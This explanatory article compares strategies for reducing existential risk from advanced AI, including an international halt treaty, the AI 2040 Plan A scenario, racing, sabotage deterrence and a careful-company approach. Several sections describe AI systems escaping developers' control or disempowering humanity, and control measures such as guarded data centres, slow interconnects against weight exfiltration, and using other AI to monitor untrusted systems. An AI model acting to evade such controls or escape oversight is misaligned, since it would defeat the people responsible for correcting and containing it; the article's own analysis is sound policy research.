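# How to compare strategies for reducing existential risk from advanced AI

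## What a strategy for reducing AI risk is

A strategy for reducing existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), also called a plan, is a set of actions and an explanation of how they would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Governments, AI companies, charities and individual researchers all act on strategies, often without having written them down. Some want an international agreement to stop work on the most powerful systems. Some would prefer that a careful company or country build those systems first, and others rely mostly on stronger defences against whatever anyone builds. Comparing strategies means asking which would leave the world safer, and under what assumptions.

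A strategy recommends what to do, whereas a forecast predicts what will happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence to 2040, and presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project does not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow its arrival until the world is ready. Events cannot refute a recommendation in the way they can refute a forecast, because if governments ignore the recommendation, nobody finds out how it would have turned out.

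### Existential risk and the harms behind it

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). It is a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. His later paper, *Existential Risk*, refers to premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. Most disasters don't qualify because their harm isn't permanent. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, which would be horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover. The same empire would qualify if AI made it impossible to overthrow.

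Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI that exceeds people at most cognitive tasks to bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They expect the worst dangers later, when AI systems surpass humanity in everything of strategic importance. The danger at that stage depends heavily on alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Barnett and Scher think the necessary research may take decades, but they concede that nobody knows exactly how hard the problem is.

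They name four harms that a strategy should prevent. Loss of control means that AI disempowers humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, and they think extinction would probably follow. Misuse means that malicious or careless people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance by making a biological weapon. War means an AI-related conflict between great powers. Lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, and in the extreme case one authoritarian regime rules the world and no one can remove it.

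A strategy can lower one of these risks and raise another. Barnett and Scher rate a US government project that races to build superintelligence as low risk for misuse and high risk for everything else. They rate a global halt as low risk for everything except lock-in, which they rate as medium. The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher openly favour the halt, so the ratings are better evidence of the direction of the trade-offs than of their size.

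The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, covers many more harms, from scams to lost jobs, most of which are not existential. It also describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. According to the report, the evidence on dangers that depend on future AI capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Anyone comparing strategies against existential risk therefore has to rely more on argument than on past cases.

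### End states, theories of victory, objectives and projects

People use "strategy" for four different things, so two people can seem to disagree when one is talking about a goal and the other about a way to reach it.

An end state is a condition of the world in which the danger is over. Convergence Analysis, a research group, calls this an endgame and says it must provide existential security, meaning that the risk from AI is negligible either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. The group asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. It also wants the end state to leave options open, which rules out a secure dystopia.

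The bar is this high because a constant annual risk, however small, makes catastrophe all but certain eventually. If the annual probability is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the expected time to failure is 1/*p*. An expected time of 1,000 years corresponds to *p* = 0.1%, or roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe within a century. At 300 years the chance is about 28%, which few people would call negligible, so the lower end of the group's range looks too lenient. The argument also assumes that the risk stays constant. If the annual risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 18%. A world that is still dangerous but quickly getting safer may therefore be a tolerable goal.

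A theory of victory, a term from warfare, combines an end state with a plausible route to it. For Convergence Analysis, plausibility rules out persuading every AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. The route must also help people decide what to do, which rules out relying on luck, such as an unforeseen technical barrier that permanently halts progress.

A policy objective is narrower. It is a change in law or practice that someone can pursue without settling on an end state. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about the AI Futures Project's scenario, asks people who work at this level whether they have any picture of that end state. A project is narrower still, and may be a single study, tool or draft bill.

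Better security at AI developers shows how an objective differs from a project. The objective is to stop thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) and the unpublished methods behind them. In May 2025, when Barnett and Scher wrote, AI developers fell far short of security that could withstand a determined state. One project towards that objective, from their catalogue of about 400 research questions, is a historical study of information controls such as those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

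Advocates of very different strategies can support that objective. Someone who wants a global halt needs it because every stolen copy adds another party for the agreement to restrain. Someone who wants the United States to win a race needs it to protect the American lead. Someone who favors light regulation needs it because theft would bring foreign rivals level with American companies and make everyone hurry. These people agree that security should increase, but whether an increase helps, and how much is enough, depends on the strategy. Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Security there has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough that rival states can see what is going on and interfere, so the strategy fails if security gets too strong.

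### The best strategy for whom

The best strategy for humanity as a whole is the combination of everyone's actions that would have the best outcome, but nobody controls that combination. A government controls its laws, treaties and agencies. A company decides what to train, release and protect. A funder decides where to give money, and a researcher decides how to spend some years of work. Each has to consider what they can change and what would happen if they did nothing.

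A person can consistently think a halt on frontier AI is best for the world and still spend the year studying chip monitoring. Barnett and Scher, for example, believe the best course for the world is a halt, possibly for decades, but that there is not yet enough political will for one (political will is how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept to reduce AI risk). So their main request today is for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments decide to. They also divide the work by who can do it. They leave security against the most capable states to people in government and at AI companies, who may have more experience with such adversaries, and they expect to make progress on only a small part of their own list.

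Considering what would happen without a strategy can completely change an assessment of it. A funder who pays for a project that another funder would have covered in effect funds whatever the other funder does with the money saved. The value of a company stopping alone depends on whether this leaves the lead to a less careful rival or persuades others to stop as well.

This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse. Otto Frisch, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said people began work on the atomic bomb because there was a war on and some German scientists had probably had the same idea. The German programme never came close to a bomb. If AI developers all go ahead because each thinks someone else will build it anyway, together they create the race that each believed was inevitable.

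### The case for a theory of victory, and an objection

Convergence Analysis argues that people in AI governance should work from a theory of victory instead of a list of dangers. It compares this to learning chess openings. A beginner can study each opening trap separately or learn an opening system such as the London, an arrangement of pieces that a player can set up without much thought about each of the opponent's moves. New players often find the system easier. Similarly, the group suggests that working towards one good end state may be easier than fending off loss of control, misuse and other dangers one at a time.

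Its other argument is that people working to reduce risk can hinder each other. A measure against one harm can weaken the measures against another, and organisations that never say which end state they want may pursue incompatible ones without noticing. In security, for example, a country that hides and hardens its data centres to protect a lead also destroys the visibility that a later agreement with its rivals would depend on. Barnett and Scher suggest early agreements against secret development for that reason.

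Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate theories without choosing between them: a moratorium, a single AI-backed authority that enforces safety, and an effort to keep defensive technology ahead of offensive technology. It advises people who cannot choose to prefer work that supports several theories, such as raising public awareness of AI risk or strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. It advises them to commit fully to one theory, or to a small group of compatible ones, only where little such work exists. It also expects a good theory to set out different end states and routes for different conditions, such as whether alignment is hard or easy.

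One reader of the group's essay objected that the approach cannot work for AI, because theories of victory in war come from studying what failed in earlier wars, and nobody has experienced the arrival of transformative AI. The nearest precedent Convergence Analysis can offer is nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein wanted a world government to control them. Shortly after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. The reader answered that spies at Los Alamos had ended that monopoly. The group replied that the Soviet Union still needed a few years to build a bomb after the theft, and that Russell's proposal relied on coercion, not secrecy.

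Nuclear weapons are a weak precedent, and Convergence Analysis itself gives most of the reasons. Everyone has peaceful reasons to want advanced AI, whereas nuclear weapons have one use. A thief can copy a trained model, but building a bomb takes the resources of a state. AI could also escape its developers' control during development, which nuclear weapons do not do. Finally, no nuclear theory of victory has succeeded. Convergence Analysis argues that mutual deterrence falls short of existential security because it works only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally.

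The objection seriously weakens the chess comparison. Players can trust the London system because many games have shown what it is good for, and it appeals to beginners because it demands little attention to the opponent. AI governance has no such track record, and the people working on it have rivals who react to what they do. The argument about incompatible efforts holds up much better, since it only requires people to be willing to say what outcome they are aiming for. Until there is more experience, a theory of victory for AI is a hypothesis, and those who hold one should expect to revise it.

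### Two difficulties in comparing strategies

Nobody can observe how an untried strategy would have turned out. The same is true in most of politics, but there people can at least learn from their failures. The article *existential risk*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that nobody can live through an extinction and learn from the mistake. Survival so far is also weak evidence that a strategy is sound, because it could be the result of good luck, and nobody would be left to observe the cases where luck ran out.

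The other difficulty is that some strategies are not public. Convergence Analysis urges people to make their theories of victory explicit and, "when appropriate", public. Some people decide against publishing because a plan may stop working once a rival or attacker can read it. Everyone else then has to decide whether to trust, fund or join a strategy they cannot examine.

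## Strategies that stop or slow AI by agreement

A company or country that stops developing AI on its own gains little time if its rivals carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other developers, one of those would probably catch up in a couple of years. People who think AI safety needs longer than that therefore look for an agreement that binds every serious developer.

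Two groups have worked out such an agreement in detail. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would halt the advance of general-purpose AI, potentially for decades. The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 Plan A would let AI improve under joint supervision until superintelligence arrives around 2040. Both proposals begin with a deal between the United States and China and control AI through the specialised chips that train and run it. Leading developers need thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs.

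### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body runs the agreement from day to day, and either country can veto its decisions. The head of that body can change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other countries have a reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

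The draft forbids superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, so in practice the draft limits the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | Free of oversight |
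| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an official list |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below the training compute that developers were already using in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models, but nobody could improve them much through further training. The technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

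Leaving old models in use is safe only if they cannot do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues thought this was true of the models of August 2025. They concede that if models could automate AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as what they train, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. A later agreement would leave more capable models in use. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. If he is right, a halt signed in 2029 would need much stronger controls than the draft contains.

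### How inspectors would check a halt

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips, but foreign inspectors would have access to the facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. On optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster that size could therefore complete a small training run but would struggle to complete a forbidden one.

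Smaller clusters are harder to find. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. They considered dealing with the largest sites in the first ten days and smaller ones later. That would be easier for inspectors but would give governments more time to hide chips.

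Inspectors would then have to tell whether the declared chips were training a new model or running an old one. They could watch the site, measure its power use, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts such limits with network taps. A limit concerns only how much data passes between machines and how fast, whereas a tap usually collects the data itself, so limits should be easier for a company or an army with secrets to accept.

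Outside research gives some support to the claim that all this is feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from an Oxford research group, concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. One of its schemes requires governments to build special hardware and install it in data centres first. MIRI's draft would take effect before such hardware was ready, so it relies on on-site inspectors. Owners would have to switch off any chips if the inspectors could not be sure what those chips were doing. The halt could therefore begin early, but companies might lose the use of many chips until the hardware was ready.

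### Why the draft restricts research

Limits on computation become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, so a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could perform in about nine days. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong for governments to monitor those even if they could. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own.

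For this reason the draft also bans some research. Nobody could work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on ways to train a model across many scattered chips, or on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to monitor many of them.

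A large secret project would probably attract notice, but the paper acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI undetected. Preventing such research is the hardest part of enforcing the agreement, because the discoveries that would most undermine the limits on computation may also need the fewest people and chips.

### Breaches, costs and the end of the halt

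A government that discovers a forbidden training run on its territory must report and stop it. If a country openly defies the agreement, the others begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can then disrupt its AI projects by other means. Keeping chips in known places makes them easier to disable. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer still, because a country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

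The halt has no fixed end date. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Further development might then take place in one cautious project under global monitoring. The proposal accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it calls on governments to prepare for a much longer one in case alignment turns out to be very difficult.

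They also concede serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, inspections could expose secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, since under present conditions between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence soon will find this persuasive, but anyone who thinks AI progress will stall by itself has reason to see the monitoring as a heavy burden with little benefit.

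Scher and colleagues still acknowledged in a July 2026 conference version that there is not enough political will for any of this. They therefore suggest introducing the agreement in stages, from measures that build confidence and transparency up to the full halt. Countries have usually arrived at arms control this way. But Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that delay makes the final stage harder, because chips spread, algorithms improve and governments may start secret projects in the meantime.

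### AI 2040 Plan A

The scenario Plan A starts in the late 2020s, when the US government concludes that it can't safely slow AI while China continues, and offers China a deal. The two countries forbid intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce more capable successors, but let ordinary progress continue. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wants development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year" (quoted in Axios). Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the other's companies are doing, so there is no global regulator. Other countries with major AI programmes or a place in the chip industry join later.

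The first step is to control the chips. Factories sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries present. Investigators find existing chips from their physical footprint and sales records, and owners move them to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of AI computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If these estimates are even roughly right, money is not the main obstacle.

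The AI Futures Project wants data centres that train new models to publish their activity, including the models' design and alignment methods, while those that serve customers keep their work private. Publishing is meant to let outsiders spot dangerous practices and to help other companies and countries catch up.

In the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts in nearly every profession. During this pause the number of AI systems keeps growing, and many of them work on alignment. Their makers do not assume that these systems are trustworthy, so they keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and use AI from other companies and countries to watch them. These precautions would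 not hold a superintelligence, so nobody builds one yet. If the alignment research succeeds, governments give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, and superintelligence follows. If not, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Most people would still experience rapid change during the slowdown. In the scenario, annual economic growth reaches about 85% in the early 2030s, and governments later cap it at one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend funded by AI. MIRI's halt would disrupt everyday life much less.

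The two groups also disagree about whether AI can do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too unreliable to trust with it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might need only a few years. That estimate assumes the AI researchers are already aligned. Plan A would first have to align them while keeping them under guard, and MIRI doubts that step.

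### Hidden chips and better algorithms

An agreement might restrain only the countries that comply with it. *Introducing Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, considers a case in which China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to develop dangerous military AI. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is a reason for Plan A not to take too long, since the agreement becomes less safe if the hidden project has time to finish.

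Smuggling shows how uncertain the 1.5% is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Sales records would not lead investigators to these chips. Under Plan A, investigators could also use inspections, which China would have agreed to, and look for the high power use of large data centres. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, smuggled chips would be the obvious ones to leave off its list.

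A hidden project also becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A would fail for this reason. If researchers can still publish freely, one of them may find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controlling big data centres will no longer help. The reader wanted penalties for spreading new methods, which is close to what MIRI proposes.

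The authors replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that banning researchers from discussing certain ideas would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. They were willing to consider stricter rules if there were political will and a way to limit the harm. Another person in the discussion thought secrecy itself was dangerous because, if both governments secretly knew of a very efficient algorithm, either could use it without the other finding out.

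Whether Plan A's controls are enough depends largely on how much algorithmic progress needs large computers. One participant estimated that about 90% of it does. If so, a small group working outside the monitored data centres would make little headway, and Plan A's controls would cover most of the danger. If such a group could still make a major breakthrough, MIRI's ban on research looks necessary, even though it is very hard to enforce.

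### What happens if Plan A breaks down

Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres but don't use them to create superintelligence. If the agreement later failed, Kokotajlo says, they could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had at the start. The agreement would have delayed the race but made it faster and more dangerous.

One proposed answer is to destroy the data centres built since the deal. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres in a third country near its rival. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. Both would then return to roughly the computing power they had before the agreement.

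They would not return to what they knew before it, because researchers would remember the methods they had published and people might have saved copies of the newer models. The economic cost would also be enormous, because by the late 2030s AI would be doing most of the work in both countries. That cost should discourage governments from breaking the agreement, but it also makes the threat harder to believe, since a government that destroys its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own.

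### Plan S and the variant that restricts compute

Plan S, the shutdown alternative in the same scenario, would halt scaling for at least several years. In the version Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, nobody may create new AI models, but companies can keep running existing ones and build data centres for them. He thinks that even under these rules, AI would change the world over the following two decades about as much as the internet did. The scenario describes Plan S only briefly and gives it no definite ending. MIRI's draft comes closest to a full set of rules for Plan S, although it would still allow small training runs. The AI Futures Project considers Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

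Another variant, Plan A*, keeps computing power scarce and lets research on algorithms continue, whereas Plan A expands computing power and holds back algorithms. The person who suggested it, in the same discussion of the announcement, believes that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. The AI Futures Project counts it among about five plans that can compete with the version it published.

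Plan A* deals directly with the problem of a later race, because there would be no large stock of chips to race with. It would also limit the damage from a sudden breakthrough in algorithms. But a secret project could use every improvement that other researchers published. The estimate of 15 to 30 years also depends on scarce chips slowing research on algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 14 million in 15 years, which is more than any limit on chips could offset.

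### Whether governments would sign

China might refuse a deal that left it permanently in second place. The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept Plan A because it is behind and the deal would let it catch up. *Introducing Plan A* adds that Chinese leaders have the same reasons as American ones to worry about losing control of AI. MIRI's draft gives China an equal vote and a veto, but it would let American companies keep their better existing models during the halt. China therefore has less to gain from MIRI's draft than from Plan A, unless its leaders fear superintelligence more than they mind being behind.

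A deal that attracts China by offering a tie in the AI race would require the United States to give up its lead. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the US government that it has no control over events while the race continues, so the president proposes the deal. But the scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions, and a real president might respond to the same advances by trying harder to win. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. This argument about what leaders should do is weak evidence that they will do it.

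Kokotajlo has changed his mind since the scenario came out and now thinks the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. MIRI's estimate that China would catch up in six months does not contradict this, because catching up is easier than going further. But if Chinese companies could overtake American ones without building on their progress, the United States would lose its lead before China had agreed to anything.

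One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would still be in charge. He argued that a government would take over the AI companies if it believed in superintelligence, and would see no reason for a deal with China if it didn't. This is a bigger problem for Plan A than for MIRI's draft, because Plan A spreads power by keeping many companies in competition, whereas the halt MIRI proposes would work much the same whoever owned the chips.

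The scenario puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. It recommends starting now on smaller measures, such as tracking AI chips, protecting whistleblowers and developing the equipment inspectors would need. Another is limiting the share of computing power that companies can spend on research, perhaps to 20%, and reserving the rest for customers. Most of these measures would also help MIRI's agreement, so people can work on them before deciding whether AI should advance slowly or stop.

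## Strategies for developing AI under competition

Even the AI Futures Project considers Plan A unlikely, so people who want to reduce the risk also need strategies for a world without a binding agreement. A country or company can try to stay ahead of its rivals and use its lead time, the time before a rival catches up, to work on safety. Rivals can threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Or people can work on many smaller improvements without deciding the final outcome in advance.

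### A national lead

A government that wants a national lead helps its own developers move quickly and tries to slow foreign ones, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. If it succeeds, no authoritarian state can be the first to dominate the world with AI. The government also gains time to test and align its systems before anyone overtakes it.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how a government could run such a project safely, but takes no position on whether it would be wise. She points out that companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign states without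 government help. The president might be able to use existing powers over industry to reserve the chips the project needs, but it is unclear whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

Her safeguards are mostly ways to notice danger and stop. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Staff would report dangerous capabilities through an emergency channel modeled on a system the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would also develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the evidence showed that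 nobody could build AGI safely in time.

The strategy is weakest at the end, when the leader has to turn its lead into lasting safety. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the people running the project to plan how they would use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She acknowledges that this may be impossible, and says they should turn to diplomacy if it is. They may also find it hard to stop, because a government that started the project for fear of losing is unlikely to pause for long if, as MIRI estimates, its nearest competitor could catch up in six months.

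### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. They define racing as making decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They grant most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI may arrive soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that other countries are racing or soon will be.

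Supporters who believe all this see a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how good each outcome is for one country, with higher numbers better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

The country does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although both would prefer 3.

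Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is much more dangerous than this table implies. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as quantities can illustrate the objection. Suppose that racing exposes a country to extra dangers worth 1.5 points. Racing then leaves it half a point worse off if its rival holds back and half a point better off if its rival races, so it should race only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. Inspections that showed the rival was holding back could therefore change its decision, whereas in the original dilemma they would make no difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They add that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

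Competition to develop AI could lead to catastrophe in five ways. People might lose control of AI or misuse it. A rival might start a war to keep the leader from reaching AGI. Repeated disruptions might weaken societies until they collapse. People might also gradually hand over power to AI because anyone who refuses cannot compete. These hypotheses rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If the five dangers were independent and each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23%.

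Supporters' best reply is that slowing AI also slows alignment research, because researchers learn more from capable models than from weak ones, and capable models can do some of the research themselves. This is a good reason to stay close to the frontier but a weaker reason to hurry, because once a capable model exists, researchers can keep studying it for as long as they like. Supporters also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and that delay postpones these benefits. Finally, if AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent. But a rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack before that happened, which is a reason to think racing is more dangerous.

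Those who defend a national lead can also support keeping it without racing. The United States could restrict China's access to chips while slowing its own companies, which would leave more time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize governments that put speed first, so their criticism would not apply to this strategy. A rival could still launch a preventive attack, however, because it can see that another country is ahead but can't be sure how that country will use its lead.

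### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states would sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. According to the paper, satellites could easily spot an American Manhattan Project for AI, and China would not wait to see whether it worked. A superintelligence under American control would leave China at the mercy of the United States, and one that escaped control would endanger everyone. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

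The trigger is any attempt to gain a monopoly on power through AI. The clearest case is a developer that hands AI research over entirely to AI. Suppose it ran 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-class AI research, each working 100 times faster than a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take one year. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer who did this at full speed would probably lose control of the AI.

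A worried rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly interfere with training to make the model worse, and after that launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes and threats against targets unrelated to AI would come last.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrent is stable because attack is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still sabotage it. Governments would need only a shared understanding that such projects will fail, not a treaty. They could make accidents less likely by telling each other in advance how they would respond to different actions, and by building data centres far from cities. They could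 also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help them avoid attacking a data centre that only serves customers.

But a government has to know when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a company can hand over its research to AI gradually. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had already begun to build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. A rival government would have to decide how much of this justified an attack, with incomplete information about what happens inside private companies. It could start a conflict over a harmless project if it acted too early, but might miss its chance to stop a dangerous one if it waited for certainty.

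Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a developer who blames a software fault will try again. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker avoid suspicion. But to deter the next attempt, the attacker has to make its responsibility known, which gives up the secrecy that made the attack safe.

MIRI's draft treaty also allows countries to disrupt each other's projects, but only after someone has broken written rules, so everyone knows in advance what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend their standoff to last for decades. They expect it to move toward a similar arrangement, because governments that want the benefits of AI would accept inspections to protect their projects from sabotage. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a reason for governments to negotiate than as a substitute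 for an agreement.

Deterrence does not work well on terrorists, who may not care about retaliation. The second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, inspect data centres and require chips to report roughly where they are. Companies would protect model weights and check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues would not try to keep a superpower's spies out of AI companies, because they think this could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. An American lead would therefore be hard to keep, but this matters less to them because they do not want any country to have a monopoly.

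The third part, competitiveness, is about staying strong during the standoff. It includes making drones, attracting foreign AI scientists and, most importantly, making advanced chips at home, since a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's supply. This part can work against the first, because a country that builds chip factories to protect its economy also becomes better able to attempt the kind of project MAIM is meant to prevent, and its rivals may suspect that it intends to.

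### A careful company

A company can try to do on a smaller scale what a government does with a national lead. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) that a company that cares more about alignment than its competitors can pay for safety research, develop good practices for others to copy and give safety-minded people experience that makes them influential elsewhere. If it gets several months ahead, it could also run huge numbers of the first AI systems with roughly human abilities and set them to work on alignment. If alignment turned out to be too hard, the same systems could help demonstrate the danger to persuade others to slow down.

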